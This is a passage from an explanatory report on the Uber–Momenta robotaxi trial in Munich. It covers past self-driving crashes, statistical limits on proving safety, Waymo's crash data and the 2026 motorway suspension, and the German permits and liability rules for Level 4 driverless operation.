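The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded her earlier movements and predicted her path again. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing a road away from a crossing. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay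 before emergency braking to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency brake while its software was driving. The car hit Herzberg at 63 kilometres per hour.

These design choices left the safety driver as the last defence. She was looking at her phone, where a television programme was playing, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

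The US National Transportation Safety Board named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, but it also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failing to guard against complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. Cameras filmed the safety drivers, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

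The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an American industry group, published a guide to selecting, training and overseeing test drivers the year after the NTSB opened its investigation. Uber (2025) refers to the guide in its safety guidelines for companies that put self-driving cars on its platform, and describes how these companies typically run their programmes. They check applicants' driving and criminal records. Training moves from the classroom to a closed course, and from driving the car by hand to supervising the software. Trainees then ride along with an experienced driver. Safety drivers take regular breaks, follow rules on where to keep their hands and feet, and may not use hand-held devices. A monitoring system warns them as soon as it detects prolonged inattention. In Tempe, supervisors could have found such inattention only by searching old recordings.

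Two of these measures directly address the experiments' findings. Breaks counter the decline that Mackworth measured, and practising takeovers on a closed course gives safety drivers some experience of a system that fails. An attention camera helps less with the problem in Victor's experiment, where the participants were already looking at the obstacle.

It is unclear how many of these measures Momenta uses in Munich, because Uber gives them as examples and does not require them. Uber's staff judge whether a partner's safety plan is credible, visit for a demonstration and hold safety meetings, but they do not verify the evidence behind the plan. The partner remains responsible for whether the car is safe enough for public roads. Partners must also report collisions, traffic offences, complaints and other safety figures to Uber every month. If Uber applies the same requirement to Momenta,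 it will soon have monthly safety figures for the Munich trial that the public does not have.

### What takeovers measure

The most common measure of a test fleet's progress is the number of takeovers per kilometre. Takeovers are easy to count, but they happen for very different reasons. A safety driver may take over because the car is about to hit someone, because it has hesitated so long at a junction that people are honking, because a passenger feels sick, or because the route leads through a building site that the car is not yet supposed to handle.

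The takeover rate depends as much on the route and the counting rules as on the software. A developer that sends its cars to the most difficult junctions to learn from them will record more takeovers than one whose cars drive around a quiet district. In its report to the Californian authorities for 2018, Apple at first counted every takeover and recorded more than one per mile. In the middle of the year it began to count only the "important" ones, and mainly for that reason the rate fell to about one in 2,000 miles.

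Safety drivers also intervene less often once they trust the car, so a fall in takeovers may mean that the software makes fewer mistakes or that the drivers notice fewer of them.

The takeover rate is more useful for comparisons within one company, provided that the streets, the counting rules and the safety drivers' instructions stay the same. Engineers can also replay takeovers in simulation to estimate how many prevented a collision, which matters because ten takeovers that all prevented crashes are worse than a hundred that prevented none. The launch coverage gives no takeover rate for Munich, and even if Momenta published one, comparing it with another company's would show little about which car was safer.

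### How far a fleet must drive to prove its safety

Crashes are a better measure than takeovers because a crash is a harm in itself. But safe cars rarely crash, and a fleet that has had no crashes may be safe or may have been lucky. A statistical rule called the rule of three helps distinguish the two. If a fleet drives n kilometres without a crash, its true crash rate is below about 3/n per kilometre with 95% confidence.

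The derivation is short. Let λ be the true rate of crashes per kilometre. If crashes happen independently of one another and λ stays constant, the probability of driving n kilometres without one is

P(0) = e^(−λn)

The upper bound is the value of λ at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 and solving for λ gives

λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If robotaxis drove 3 million kilometres without a crash, one could be fairly sure that their true crash rate was below one per million kilometres. At any higher rate, the chance of driving that far without a crash would be less than 1 in 20.

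The crash rate to beat is that of ordinary traffic. The Federal Statistical Office counted about 291,000 crashes with injuries or deaths on German roads in 2024, which killed 2,770 people. German vehicles drive roughly 720 billion kilometres a year, according to the KBA's mileage statistics. That is about one injury crash per 2.5 million kilometres and one death per 260 million. The totals change by only a few per cent from year to year, too little to affect what follows.

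Uber and Momenta have not disclosed the size of their fleet. If it had 20 cars that each drove 200 kilometres every day, it would cover 1.46 million kilometres a year. German traffic averages one injury crash about every 2.5 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, the fleet would have to drive about three times that distance, 7.4 million kilometres, without an injury crash, which would take about five years. To show the same for deaths, it would have to drive 780 million kilometres without a fatality, which would take about 530 years.

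The five-year figure is rough because the average behind it counts crashes, while a robotaxi company counts how many of its own cars are in crashes. Waymo explains on its safety data page that most crashes involve more than one vehicle, and that the average in American police records is 1.8. If two cars each drive 100 kilometres and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 kilometres of driving, but each car has been in a crash after 100. With the American ratio, the average German vehicle would be in an injury crash about every 1.4 million kilometres, and the assumed fleet would need a little under three years. City streets also have more injury crashes per kilometre than motorways, so a benchmark for Munich alone would probably shorten the time further. The 530 years would still be impractically long after adjustments of this kind.

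The calculation is too optimistic in other respects. A fleet exactly as safe as the average could be expected to have three injury crashes in 7.4 million kilometres, with only a 5% chance of none. Even a fleet with 80% fewer crashes would have at least one almost half the time. A single crash, even one that another driver caused, would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n and increase the time needed from five years to eight.

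The formula also assumes a constant rate, but developers change their software many times a year, and strictly speaking each change restarts the count. And while a safety driver is in the car, a clean record reflects the performance of the software and the driver together. Even if the Munich trial ran for ten years without an injury, the rule of three would give no bound on the injury rate of the same cars without safety drivers.

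Regulators' minimum distances are far shorter. Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that California requires a developer of passenger cars to drive 50,000 miles (80,000 kilometres) with a safety driver, and the same distance again without one, before it can apply to run a regular service. The assumed Munich fleet would finish each stage in 20 days. But 80,000 kilometres without an injury crash would only show that the rate is below one per 27,000 kilometres, a limit more than 90 times the German average. The requirement ensures that a developer has some experience, and the regulator has to judge safety by other means. The same reform introduced "enhanced safety readiness criteria", according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement,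 Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

According to a paper from the California State Assembly, 36 companies hold a permit to test with a safety driver in the state, but only six have ever received a permit to test without one.

### Evidence that comes sooner

Developers can't wait 530 years, so they look for events that are related to deaths but happen more often. The obvious candidates are near misses, commonly defined as moments when two road users would collide within a second or two if neither changed course. If this happened once every 2,000 kilometres, the assumed Munich fleet would record about 700 cases a year, enough to tell whether a new software version does better than the last.

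To estimate crash rates from near misses, engineers need to know how many near misses occur for each crash. Researchers can estimate this ratio for human drivers from large collections of recordings. It may be quite different for software, which does not get tired or drunk but can fail to detect an object that any person would see. A car that never detects a pedestrian will not brake or swerve for them, and its own sensors may not record a near miss. Near misses are therefore good evidence of how well the car handles what it has detected, but poor evidence of what it overlooks.

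Simulation covers more situations, and engineers can repeat a dangerous one, such as a child running into the road, a million times without putting anyone at risk. However, the results are only as good as the simulated road users. Tests on a closed track involve real physics but cover only the situations that the testers thought to include.

Developers usually combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a car is safe enough for a given area and given conditions. Uber encourages its partners to prepare one. Waymo also uses a safety case to decide, before a release, whether its software is ready to drive without a human, and later checks that decision against crash statistics. The statistics have to come afterwards because they can only be collected once cars are driving without a human.

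A developer that already operates driverless cars elsewhere can at least offer its record there as evidence. Waymo has by far the longest such record that outsiders can examine.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) with no human driver in the car. The assumed Munich fleet would take about 300 years to drive that far. Waymo compares its crashes over that distance with those of human drivers in the same places, and counts every crash regardless of fault.

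The crash rates for human drivers come from police records and official mileage in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense city centres have more crashes than suburbs. American police never hear of about a third of injury crashes, so Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upwards. It does not adjust the rates for the most serious crashes or for those in which an airbag opened, which if anything makes human drivers look safer in those categories.

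On this basis, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure represents about three crashes, compared with Waymo's estimate of 58 for human drivers. There were 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear collisions, at 48%, and these made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

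The following table converts Waymo's results for injury crashes to kilometres.

| Area | Distance (million km) | Human drivers, per million km | Waymo, per million km | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 148 | 1.21 | 0.35 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 133 | 4.17 | 0.42 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 108 | 1.55 | 0.53 | −65% |
| Austin | 34 | 2.02 | 0.32 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 14 | 4.00 | 0.50 | −87% |
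| All | 437 | 2.34 | 0.42 | −82% |

The human rate in San Francisco is more than three times that in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are much closer together. This is a good sign that Waymo's performance can carry over from one city to another. Atlanta, which Waymo (2026) first included in its June update, fits this pattern.

These rates are not directly comparable with the German average of 0.40 injury crashes per million kilometres, so they don't show whether Waymo drives better than an average German. The German figure includes motorways, counts crashes instead of vehicles in crashes, and leaves out crashes that nobody reported to the police. Waymo has to include any crash in which someone alleges an injury. A fair comparison for Munich would need human rates for Munich's streets, counted in the same way.

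An independent study supports the general result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, by IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes overall. In Austin, however, Waymo's rate for all crashes was 4% higher than human drivers'. The sample there was small, and Waymo's later figures for injury crashes in the city are much better. Results from the first months in any new city, including Munich, could be just as misleading in either direction.

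### What the critics dispute

Philip Koopman, an American researcher on the safety of self-driving cars, disputes the claim that Waymo is already saving lives. He writes in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that nobody knows yet how its cars compare with human drivers on deaths. Waymo's comparison does not settle this because it puts deaths and serious injuries in one category. According to CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025), the uncertainty arises because Americans have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a fleet that has driven 96 million miles could have had none, one or several by chance.

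By the rule of three, Waymo would need 300 million miles without a death to show that it does better. It added some 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would cover 300 million in a year and a half, rather than the 20 years Koopman estimated it might take. Koopman also objected that the calculation assumes no update ever introduces a new fault, and that objection still applies.

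Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), makes a similar point in an interview with Fortune. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, quotes him as saying that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand, and says he doubts that much can be learned about today's software from miles driven in the past. His doubt is reasonable, but it can't explain the whole result. Waymo's advantage in injury crashes has stayed at 82% across its last two updates while the distance driven grew by more than a fifth, so the changes in between have at least not erased it.

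The bigger gap for Munich is the weather. Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its record nor the human rates include much driving in snow. Waymo also cannot adjust the comparison for the time of day. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars only drive on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The record is strong evidence about Waymo's system on those streets, but it doesn't show that another company's software is safe. When Waymo brings its cars to Munich, it will have to show how much of the record applies there.

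### The motorway suspension of November 2026

Waymo had to stop part of its service a week before the Munich trial began. On 5 November 2026, three of its driverless cars drove into a closed construction zone on a motorway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo stopped its driverless motorway trips in all other markets the same day. Five of 13 areas were affected, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Trips on city streets continue.

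Waymo had already tried to correct the problem. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) reports that similar incidents in May led to a first suspension and that the company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June. Waymo gradually resumed motorway trips from late July. According to Sataua, the DMV found that the cars kept entering construction zones despite the changes.

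These incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a comparison of injury crashes, even one that included motorways. They were still dangerous because people work on foot in such zones. A regulator that looked only at injuries would not have noticed the danger until a car hit a worker.

The three cars in one construction zone also show a weakness in the rule of three, which assumes that crashes are independent. That is roughly true of human drivers, because when one misreads a barrier, the next usually does not. Robotaxis in one fleet run the same software, so they will tend to make the same mistake in the same place. A fleet with a long clean record can therefore have several crashes at once when something on the road changes.

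Waymo is still testing on motorways, but with trained staff back behind the wheel. Even for the most experienced operator, removing the safety driver was not final, and it applied to a type of road rather than to the software as a whole.

Other operators' driverless cars have also failed in rare situations. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business a year later. In August 2025, a driverless car from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, fell into a construction pit in Chongqing while carrying a passenger. The passenger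 was unhurt.

### Momenta's driverless operation in China

Momenta's own driverless record would be more relevant to Munich than Waymo's, because it concerns the same developer and probably related software. When Momenta announced the Munich tests in September 2025, it already had a robotaxi service in Shanghai and planned to remove the onboard operators from its cars there by the end of the year. It now holds permits for driverless operation in Shanghai and Suzhou.

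The permits show that two Chinese cities were satisfied with Momenta's preparations. To judge the results, an outsider would need to know how far its cars have driven with nobody on board to take over, what crashes occurred in that time and with what consequences, and which software version was in use. How often remote staff had to help would also matter. The accounts of the Munich launch by Monika and by 隽宁 and 晓风 include none of these figures. Both cite the German test permit and the trained safety driver, which are good reasons to consider a supervised ride acceptable but have no bearing on an unsupervised one.

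Waymo's disclosure of its crash data is a useful standard. US rules require robotaxi companies to report crashes to the federal road safety authority, and Waymo publishes the case numbers along with its mileage so that other researchers can repeat its calculations. Waymo has an interest in the results, but anyone can check them. Momenta could let German regulators and the public check its Chinese data in the same way before it asks to remove the safety drivers in Munich.

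Even without any injury crashes, driverless cars would have to cover a long distance to show that they are safe. Suppose Momenta ran 50 of them in Shanghai for a year, each covering 200 kilometres a day, without an injury crash. They would have driven 3.65 million kilometres, and the rule of three would put their rate below one injury crash per 1.2 million kilometres. This upper bound is still twice the German average of one per 2.5 million, and there is no accepted formula for converting it from Shanghai to Munich. Momenta needs evidence from streets where its cars encounter trams, snow and Munich's cyclists, and it needs a safety driver until it has that evidence.

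## The permits needed for testing and for driverless service

Momenta has a KBA test permit, which lets it test its Level 4 system on city streets throughout Germany with a supervisor on site. To run the cars without a driver, it would need an operating permit for the vehicle, approval of the operating area, registration and a technical supervisor. A paid service would also need a licence under passenger transport law.

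The legal basis is the Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, StVG). In 2021 Germany added sections 1d to 1l, which define Level 4 driving (1d), set the technical requirements (1e), divide the duties between the car's keeper, the technical supervisor and the manufacturer (1f) and regulate tests (1i). The keeper (Halter) is the person or company that uses a car on its own account and pays its running costs. The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV), a 2022 ordinance from the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, sets out the procedures. A law of 12 May 2026 most recently amended both texts. A separate ordinance of July 2025 covers remote driving, in which a person steers the car from elsewhere.

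### What Momenta's test permit allows

Momenta announced the permit on 29 July 2026. Neither its announcement nor the trade-press article *Momenta Receives Nationwide L4 Testing Approval from the German KBA* specifies the vehicles covered, the conditions or the duration. The first place to check for these details is the KBA's regularly updated list of test permits.

Under the AFGBV, a test permit applies to particular vehicles. Each must already have an ordinary type approval or individual approval, and the developer must have added the self-driving equipment afterwards. This supports the guess that the Munich robotaxis are adapted series cars. The permit normally lasts at most four years, so Momenta's should expire by July 2030. The KBA must then extend it by two years at a time if Momenta still meets the conditions and the tests so far give no reason to refuse.

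The keeper applies for the permit, according to the KBA's *Testing approval*. Momenta or its German subsidiary is therefore probably the keeper of the Munich cars, although neither company has confirmed this. The keeper must submit a development concept that describes the changes to the car and the functions under test, and show that everyone involved is competent and reliable. Someone must be able to switch the system off at any time and override it on the spot.

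The concept must also provide for giving the KBA data that do not identify anyone. These include how often and for how long the system was on, when it was switched off, faults with the software version, the weather, speed and acceleration. The KBA is therefore entitled to information similar to the takeover figures that Momenta has not published. It may use the data to judge road safety and develop the rules, but must delete them once the government has finished evaluating the law.

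During tests of a Level 4 system, a technical supervisor must be on site and watch the car continuously. The safety driver in Munich is therefore a legal requirement. The KBA can exempt test cars from many other rules, including most of the AFGBV, but not from this one, so Momenta cannot turn the trial into a driverless service by asking for looser test conditions. The AFGBV does not specify whether the supervisor must sit behind the wheel.

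### Was Momenta the first Chinese company?

The claim that Momenta was the first Chinese company with a nationwide permit for Level 4 testing in Germany is plausible but unproven. *Momenta secures nationwide permit for L4 testing on German urban roads* (Monika, 2026) attributes it to Momenta and Chinese state media. *China's Momenta wins nationwide Level 4 testing permit in Germany* (Huang, 2026) presents it as fact but offers no evidence in the opening of the article. Momenta's announcement of 29 July omits the claim, which is odd because the company had good reason to advertise it.

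To confirm it, someone would have to identify every permit holder on the KBA's list that has a Chinese parent company and compare the scope of their permits. The answer could depend on which companies count as Chinese, because Chinese groups also own European carmakers and suppliers.

The permit's nationwide scope is also less remarkable than it sounds. Monika contrasts it with permits that require a new application in each city, but in Germany a federal authority issues test permits, and the AFGBV does not require a separately approved operating area for tests. By April 2026 the KBA had approved about 250 vehicles for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions, according to *Autonomes Fahren – Rechtslage und Markteinführung in Deutschland* by the Bundestag's research service (2026). Even if Momenta is the first Chinese company to receive such approval, that does not show that its cars drive better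 than the others.

### The operating permit for the vehicle

The following table lists the four requirements for driverless operation.

| Requirement | Who applies | Who decides | Main proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating permit | Manufacturer | KBA | Safety concepts, test scenarios, driving tests |
| Operating area | Keeper | Authority responsible under state law | Map of the streets, suitability for this car, qualified staff |
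| Registration | Keeper | Vehicle registration office | The two approvals above and liability insurance |
| Technical supervisor | Keeper appoints the person | Authority responsible under state law, as part of the area approval | Engineering qualification, training, licence, clean record |

The operating permit is the hardest to get. On 27 April 2026 the KBA told the research service that no vehicle in Germany had one for Level 4.

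The manufacturer has to submit an operating manual, a description of the system, safety concepts for the driving function and the computer systems, and a catalogue of test scenarios. It also has to provide evidence that the car can handle conditions that occur in its operating area but cannot be reproduced in a test, which in Munich might include certain kinds of snowfall. The manufacturer lends the KBA a car free of charge, and the Federal Office for Information Security helps assess protection against hacking.

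The KBA then selects scenarios from the catalogue, and some of the tests must take place in real traffic. Testers may deliberately cause faults or take the car into surroundings it was not designed for. The tests must be able to show that the car is safer than human-driven vehicles, which is hard to prove with a small fleet.

Many of the requirements in the AFGBV concern ordinary city driving. The car has to recognise police hand signals, emergency vehicles, building sites, and worn or missing lane markings. It must allow for other vehicles braking at up to 10 metres per second squared, which would stop a car at 50 kilometres per hour within about 10 metres. It must also stay more than three seconds away from a collision with anyone who has priority, unless the manufacturer can justify a smaller margin. In the right-turn example, the car and the cyclist were four seconds from the same spot,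 so the car would have one second to change its speed or path before it broke this rule.

If a crash that endangers someone's life is unavoidable, the software must not choose between people based on personal characteristics. It also must not treat the safety of people outside the car as less important than that of its passengers.

An application can fail if the documents fall short, the car fails its tests, or the KBA concludes that the car would endanger people or disrupt traffic. The KBA must revoke a permit it has granted if the manufacturer has falsified test results or withheld important data, if someone has changed the car without approval so that it no longer meets the conditions, or if a danger to life cannot be ruled out. It can suspend the permit while it investigates, and it can demand access to the software and algorithms.

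The AFGBV's rule on changes would affect Momenta in particular. The KBA must approve changes to a car with an operating permit before anyone uses them, and a new generation of the driving model, such as the step from the R6 to the R7, would hardly count as minor. The association of German transport companies, VDV, wants an exception for updates that only improve comfort, so that they don't lead to a new assessment of the whole system. That is reasonable for a screen menu but harder to apply to an end-to-end model, because training it to brake more smoothly can also change how the car reacts to a cyclist.

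It is also unclear who would apply for the permit for the Munich cars and have to vouch for their safety, because Uber and Momenta have not named the model. The manufacturer could be the carmaker or a company that converts finished cars into robotaxis.

### Approval of the operating area

An operating permit shows what a vehicle can do in general, but not whether it can cope with a particular junction in Moosach. The keeper therefore chooses an operating area and applies for its approval to the authority responsible under Bavarian state law. The application must include a digital map of the streets, a description of the purpose and conditions of the service, and proof that a technical supervisor can switch off the system or approve a manoeuvre anywhere in the area at any time.

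The authority checks whether the car can handle these streets, whether the infrastructure meets the car's technical needs, and whether the service would add significantly to the usual risks of local traffic. Other public interests, such as protection from noise and pollution, can also prevent approval. If the city is not the responsible authority, that authority has to consult the city but does not need its consent. On federal motorways, the federal motorway company is responsible, which would matter for trips to the airport.

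An area can fail to get approval because of poor mobile reception, since the car needs a stable connection to its technical supervisor. A keeper could leave out a street with a dead spot, but leaving out several would make the service less useful. The authority may also approve the area but prohibit passengers for an initial period, so a driverless Munich service might have to begin with empty cars.

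The authority must withdraw the approval if the keeper lets the cars drive themselves outside the area or if the supervisor can no longer release manoeuvres. If the streets temporarily stop meeting the technical requirements, for example during large building works, the authority can suspend the approval until the keeper shows that the cars can still drive safely.

Authorities have little experience with these decisions. The transport ministry published guidelines in 2024 to make them more uniform, but these are only recommendations. Companies fear that each state will develop its own procedure, according to a study by the Fraunhofer IAO research institute that the research service summarises. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper by the German digital industry association Bitkom, calls for harmonised approvals and clear responsibilities.

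In April 2026 the planners of a simulation project were still asking the transport ministry and the KBA to help test whether the procedure works in practice. Their letter, listed in the Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages as *Simulationsprojekt Überprüfung einer Realfahrt im Rahmen der Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung*, mentions an earlier project that simulated the approval process with the KBA and the state of Baden-Württemberg. Such simulations should help the first real applicants, but they also show how new the process is.

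Bavaria has promised to speed up the permit procedure. In August 2026, Florian Herrmann, head of the Bavarian State Chancellery, said he wanted to "cut red tape and remove regulatory barriers", as quoted in The Next Web's *Waymo is coming to Munich, with commercial service targeted for late 2027* (2026). The state can simplify its own part of the procedure but cannot lower the federal requirements for the vehicle.

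### Registration and inspections

The keeper can register the car once it has both approvals and liability insurance, and this step should be routine. The registration office records in the vehicle's papers that the system may drive only in the approved area. If the area approval lapses, the keeper must take the car off the road immediately, even if nothing is wrong with it.

After registration, the keeper must ensure that someone test-drives the car every day before service and checks the brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis and sensors. A full inspection follows every 90 days. The general roadworthiness test is due every six months, compared with two years for an ordinary private car in Germany, or three for a new one. The people responsible for this work need a master craftsman's certificate in vehicle mechanics or an equivalent technical qualification with at least three years' experience,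 plus training by the manufacturer.

### The technical supervisor

The technical supervisor can approve manoeuvres that the car suggests, but does not steer it. Suppose the delivery van from the first example of a Level 4 ride blocks the lane, and the car could pass it only by crossing a solid line. Because that would break the traffic rules, the car has to enter what the law calls a minimal-risk state, in which it stands still in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. It sends the supervisor data on the situation and suggests driving round the van. If the supervisor approves, the car checks the manoeuvre again and carries it out itself. It must not do so if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone.

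The supervisor can also switch the system off. If that happens, or if the radio connection breaks, the car again has to reach a safe stop by itself. Unlike a safety driver, the supervisor therefore does not have to react within a second to keep the car safe. A network failure would still stop the service and could leave several cars standing in the street at once.

The supervisor needs a degree or state-certified technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. The AFGBV also requires a driving licence, training by the manufacturer and a certificate of good conduct. A candidate with more than three points for traffic offences is ineligible. With the keeper's consent, the supervisor can use assistants with at least three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade. They have to train with the manufacturer every year and pass a practical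 test with simulated breakdowns.

According to the Fraunhofer study, companies consider these qualifications too demanding, and the requirements add to the cost of staffing a control room. A person who decides whether a car may cross a solid line needs good judgement in traffic more than an engineering degree. But the supervisor must also find out why a car entered the minimal-risk state before letting it continue, and that may well require an engineer. If a defect caused the stop, the car may not drive itself again until it has been repaired. If the stopped car endangers traffic, the operator must remove it at once.

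The authority will refuse to approve the operating area if the keeper has too few qualified people or no suitable control room. It must withdraw an existing approval if the staff or equipment become inadequate.

### EU type approval as an alternative

A manufacturer can also choose European type approval. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the rules for Level 4 systems and covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a defined area, vehicles on fixed routes between two points, and automated parking. In Germany the KBA also issues these approvals, but they are valid throughout the European Union, which would suit Uber and Momenta's plan to expand to other European cities.

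Type approval is limited to small series of at most 1,500 vehicles a year in the EU. The European Commission said in 2022 that it wanted to gain experience with small numbers and develop rules for larger series by July 2024. The limit still applied when the research service completed its report on 28 May 2026.

The limit of 1,500 new cars a year would be plenty for a service in Munich alone. It matters more to a carmaker, which has to spread development and approval costs over the cars it can sell. If the carmaker supplied ten European cities, each could receive an average of only 150 a year.

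Even with EU approval, the companies would need separate approval of the operating area under German law. EU approval also requires that vehicles that can be driven both by a person and by the system switch between the two modes only when stationary. In the Munich trial, a safety driver has to be able to take over in the middle of a turn, so the companies could not make the service driverless just by removing the safety driver from the same test car.

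### The RAION shuttle as a test case

The Technical University of Braunschweig has gone through part of the German process with RAION, a self-driving research shuttle. Its Institute of Automotive Engineering had worked on road approval since 2023, with ten research assistants and six technicians. They prepared and submitted the documents within twelve months, which TU Braunschweig's *Level 4 RAION shuttle receives road approval* (2025) calls a record time.

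On 3 December 2025, KBA staff inspected the shuttle in Braunschweig, examining its technical design and testing its safety concept. The KBA's president, Richard Damm, came to grant the approval. RAION has three layers of backup, two in the vehicle and one through roadside equipment. The institute had worked with the KBA, the inspection company TÜV Nord and Braunschweig's road traffic authority.

The university says only that it received a "road approval" under the AFGBV. RAION most likely received a test permit. Although the term sounds like an operating permit, the KBA told the research service almost five months later that no vehicle had an operating permit for Level 4. The university also described the approval as a milestone in developing the shuttle further, which fits a test permit.

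If so, a well-qualified team took between two and three years to get a research vehicle to roughly the stage that Momenta reached in July 2026. Momenta has more staff and a system that already drives in several cities, so its next application may go much faster. But that application would be for a permit that the KBA had not issued to anyone by April 2026. If Momenta took as long as RAION, counting from the start of the Munich trial, it would get an operating permit between late 2028 and late 2029. This is only a rough guide, and it excludes the time needed to approve the operating area.

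### Passenger transport law and the free rides

The Passenger Transportation Act (Personenbeförderungsgesetz, PBefG) requires anyone who carries people for payment or on a commercial basis to have a licence and a place of business in Germany. This licence is separate from the permits for the car and its supervision. Since 2021 the act has also covered on-demand services that pool several passengers' trips. An operator of driverless taxis would have to fit into one of the act's categories, most of which lawmakers designed for vehicles with drivers.

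An authority can permit temporary exceptions so that companies can try out new kinds of transport. An operator that meets the AFGBV's requirements for keepers and supervisors would probably also meet much of what the authority checks for a passenger transport licence. The research service takes this view from a 2022 study by innocam.NRW, a network for automated transport.

It is unclear whether the act covers the free rides in Munich. The act exempts free rides in passenger cars, but it treats indirect economic benefits as payment if they support a commercial activity. The Munich rides may count as paid under this rule because they promote Uber's app, help Momenta develop a product and appear alongside Uber's paid services. Uber and Momenta have not disclosed whether they have a licence or an exception for the trial, or whether the authority considers neither necessary.

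The zero fare probably has more to do with the test permit. Section 1i of the StVG allows a test car on public roads only if it is used exclusively for testing. Momenta Europe's *(Teil)-kommerzielle Personenbeförderung für autonome Fahrzeuge innerhalb der Level-4 Erprobungsphase ermöglichen* (2026), an entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, describes the current interpretation of this rule as a major obstacle to innovation and growth. The company wants the law amended to allow partly or fully commercial passenger rides during the test phase. It sent the transport ministry a two-page statement on 22 April 2026, three months before it received its permit.

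Momenta has also hired a lobbying firm, Concilius, whose *(Teil)-kommerzielle Personenbeförderung für autonome Fahrzeuge innerhalb der Level-4 Erprobungsphase ermöglichen* (2026) lists Momenta Europe as the client and calls for the same amendment in almost identical words. Schock says the trial is non-commercial. The legal position would explain why the companies offer free rides rather than discounted ones, though they have not given it as the reason.

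Charging fares, as Momenta proposes, would test demand and help finance longer tests, and a safety driver would still be on board. But a company that earns money on every trip has an incentive to keep cars running in doubtful weather or to shorten safety drivers' breaks. If parliament changes the rule, the KBA could counter this incentive by attaching conditions to the permits.

### Who is liable after a crash

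If a robotaxi injures a cyclist in Munich, the cyclist can claim compensation from the car's keeper without proving that anyone made a mistake. This strict liability applies to every car in Germany. The keeper can avoid it only in cases of force majeure, which do not normally include a software fault. The cyclist can also claim directly from the keeper's insurer, without waiting for experts to work out why the car failed to brake. For crashes caused by automated driving, the law doubles the maximum strict liability for injuries and deaths to 10 million euros.

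A human driver is liable too, unless they can show that they took proper care. A technical supervisor is liable only if the injured person proves that the supervisor neglected a duty. The safety driver in the Munich trial is legally the supervisor on site while the system is driving, but probably becomes the driver after taking the wheel, and the stricter rule would then apply. A court might have to determine to the tenth of a second when the switch happened.

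The manufacturer can be liable for a defective product. A new EU directive defines software as a product, a point lawyers had long debated, and makes it easier for injured people to prove a defect in complex technology. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it into national law.

The existing rules work well for the cyclist. The difficult disputes arise when the insurer later tries to recover its money from the manufacturer. The insurer has to prove a specific fault in software it cannot inspect, which is especially hard with an end-to-end model. The research service considers this division of costs between insurers and manufacturers the biggest open question in German liability law for self-driving cars. If Momenta is both the keeper and the developer of the Munich cars, much of the dispute would be between Momenta and its own insurer. The dispute would be more complicated if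 another company owned the fleet.

### Which steps have begun

Uber and Momenta are known to have completed only the first stage, the test permit. This permit probably allows them to extend the trial to other parts of Munich without getting an operating area approved under state law, unless the KBA has set geographical conditions. A larger trial area would therefore not mean that the trial was closer to driverless service.

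There is no public sign that anyone has applied for an operating permit or EU type approval for the cars, submitted an operating area to the Bavarian authorities, or appointed technical supervisors for driverless operation. Companies do not have to announce applications, so one may still exist. Momenta describes the test permit as a foundation for moving "toward commercial deployment", but it has not named the next permit or given a date for it. The only rule change it is known to be seeking would let it charge passengers during the test phase, with a supervisor still on site.

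## Who runs the service and what it costs

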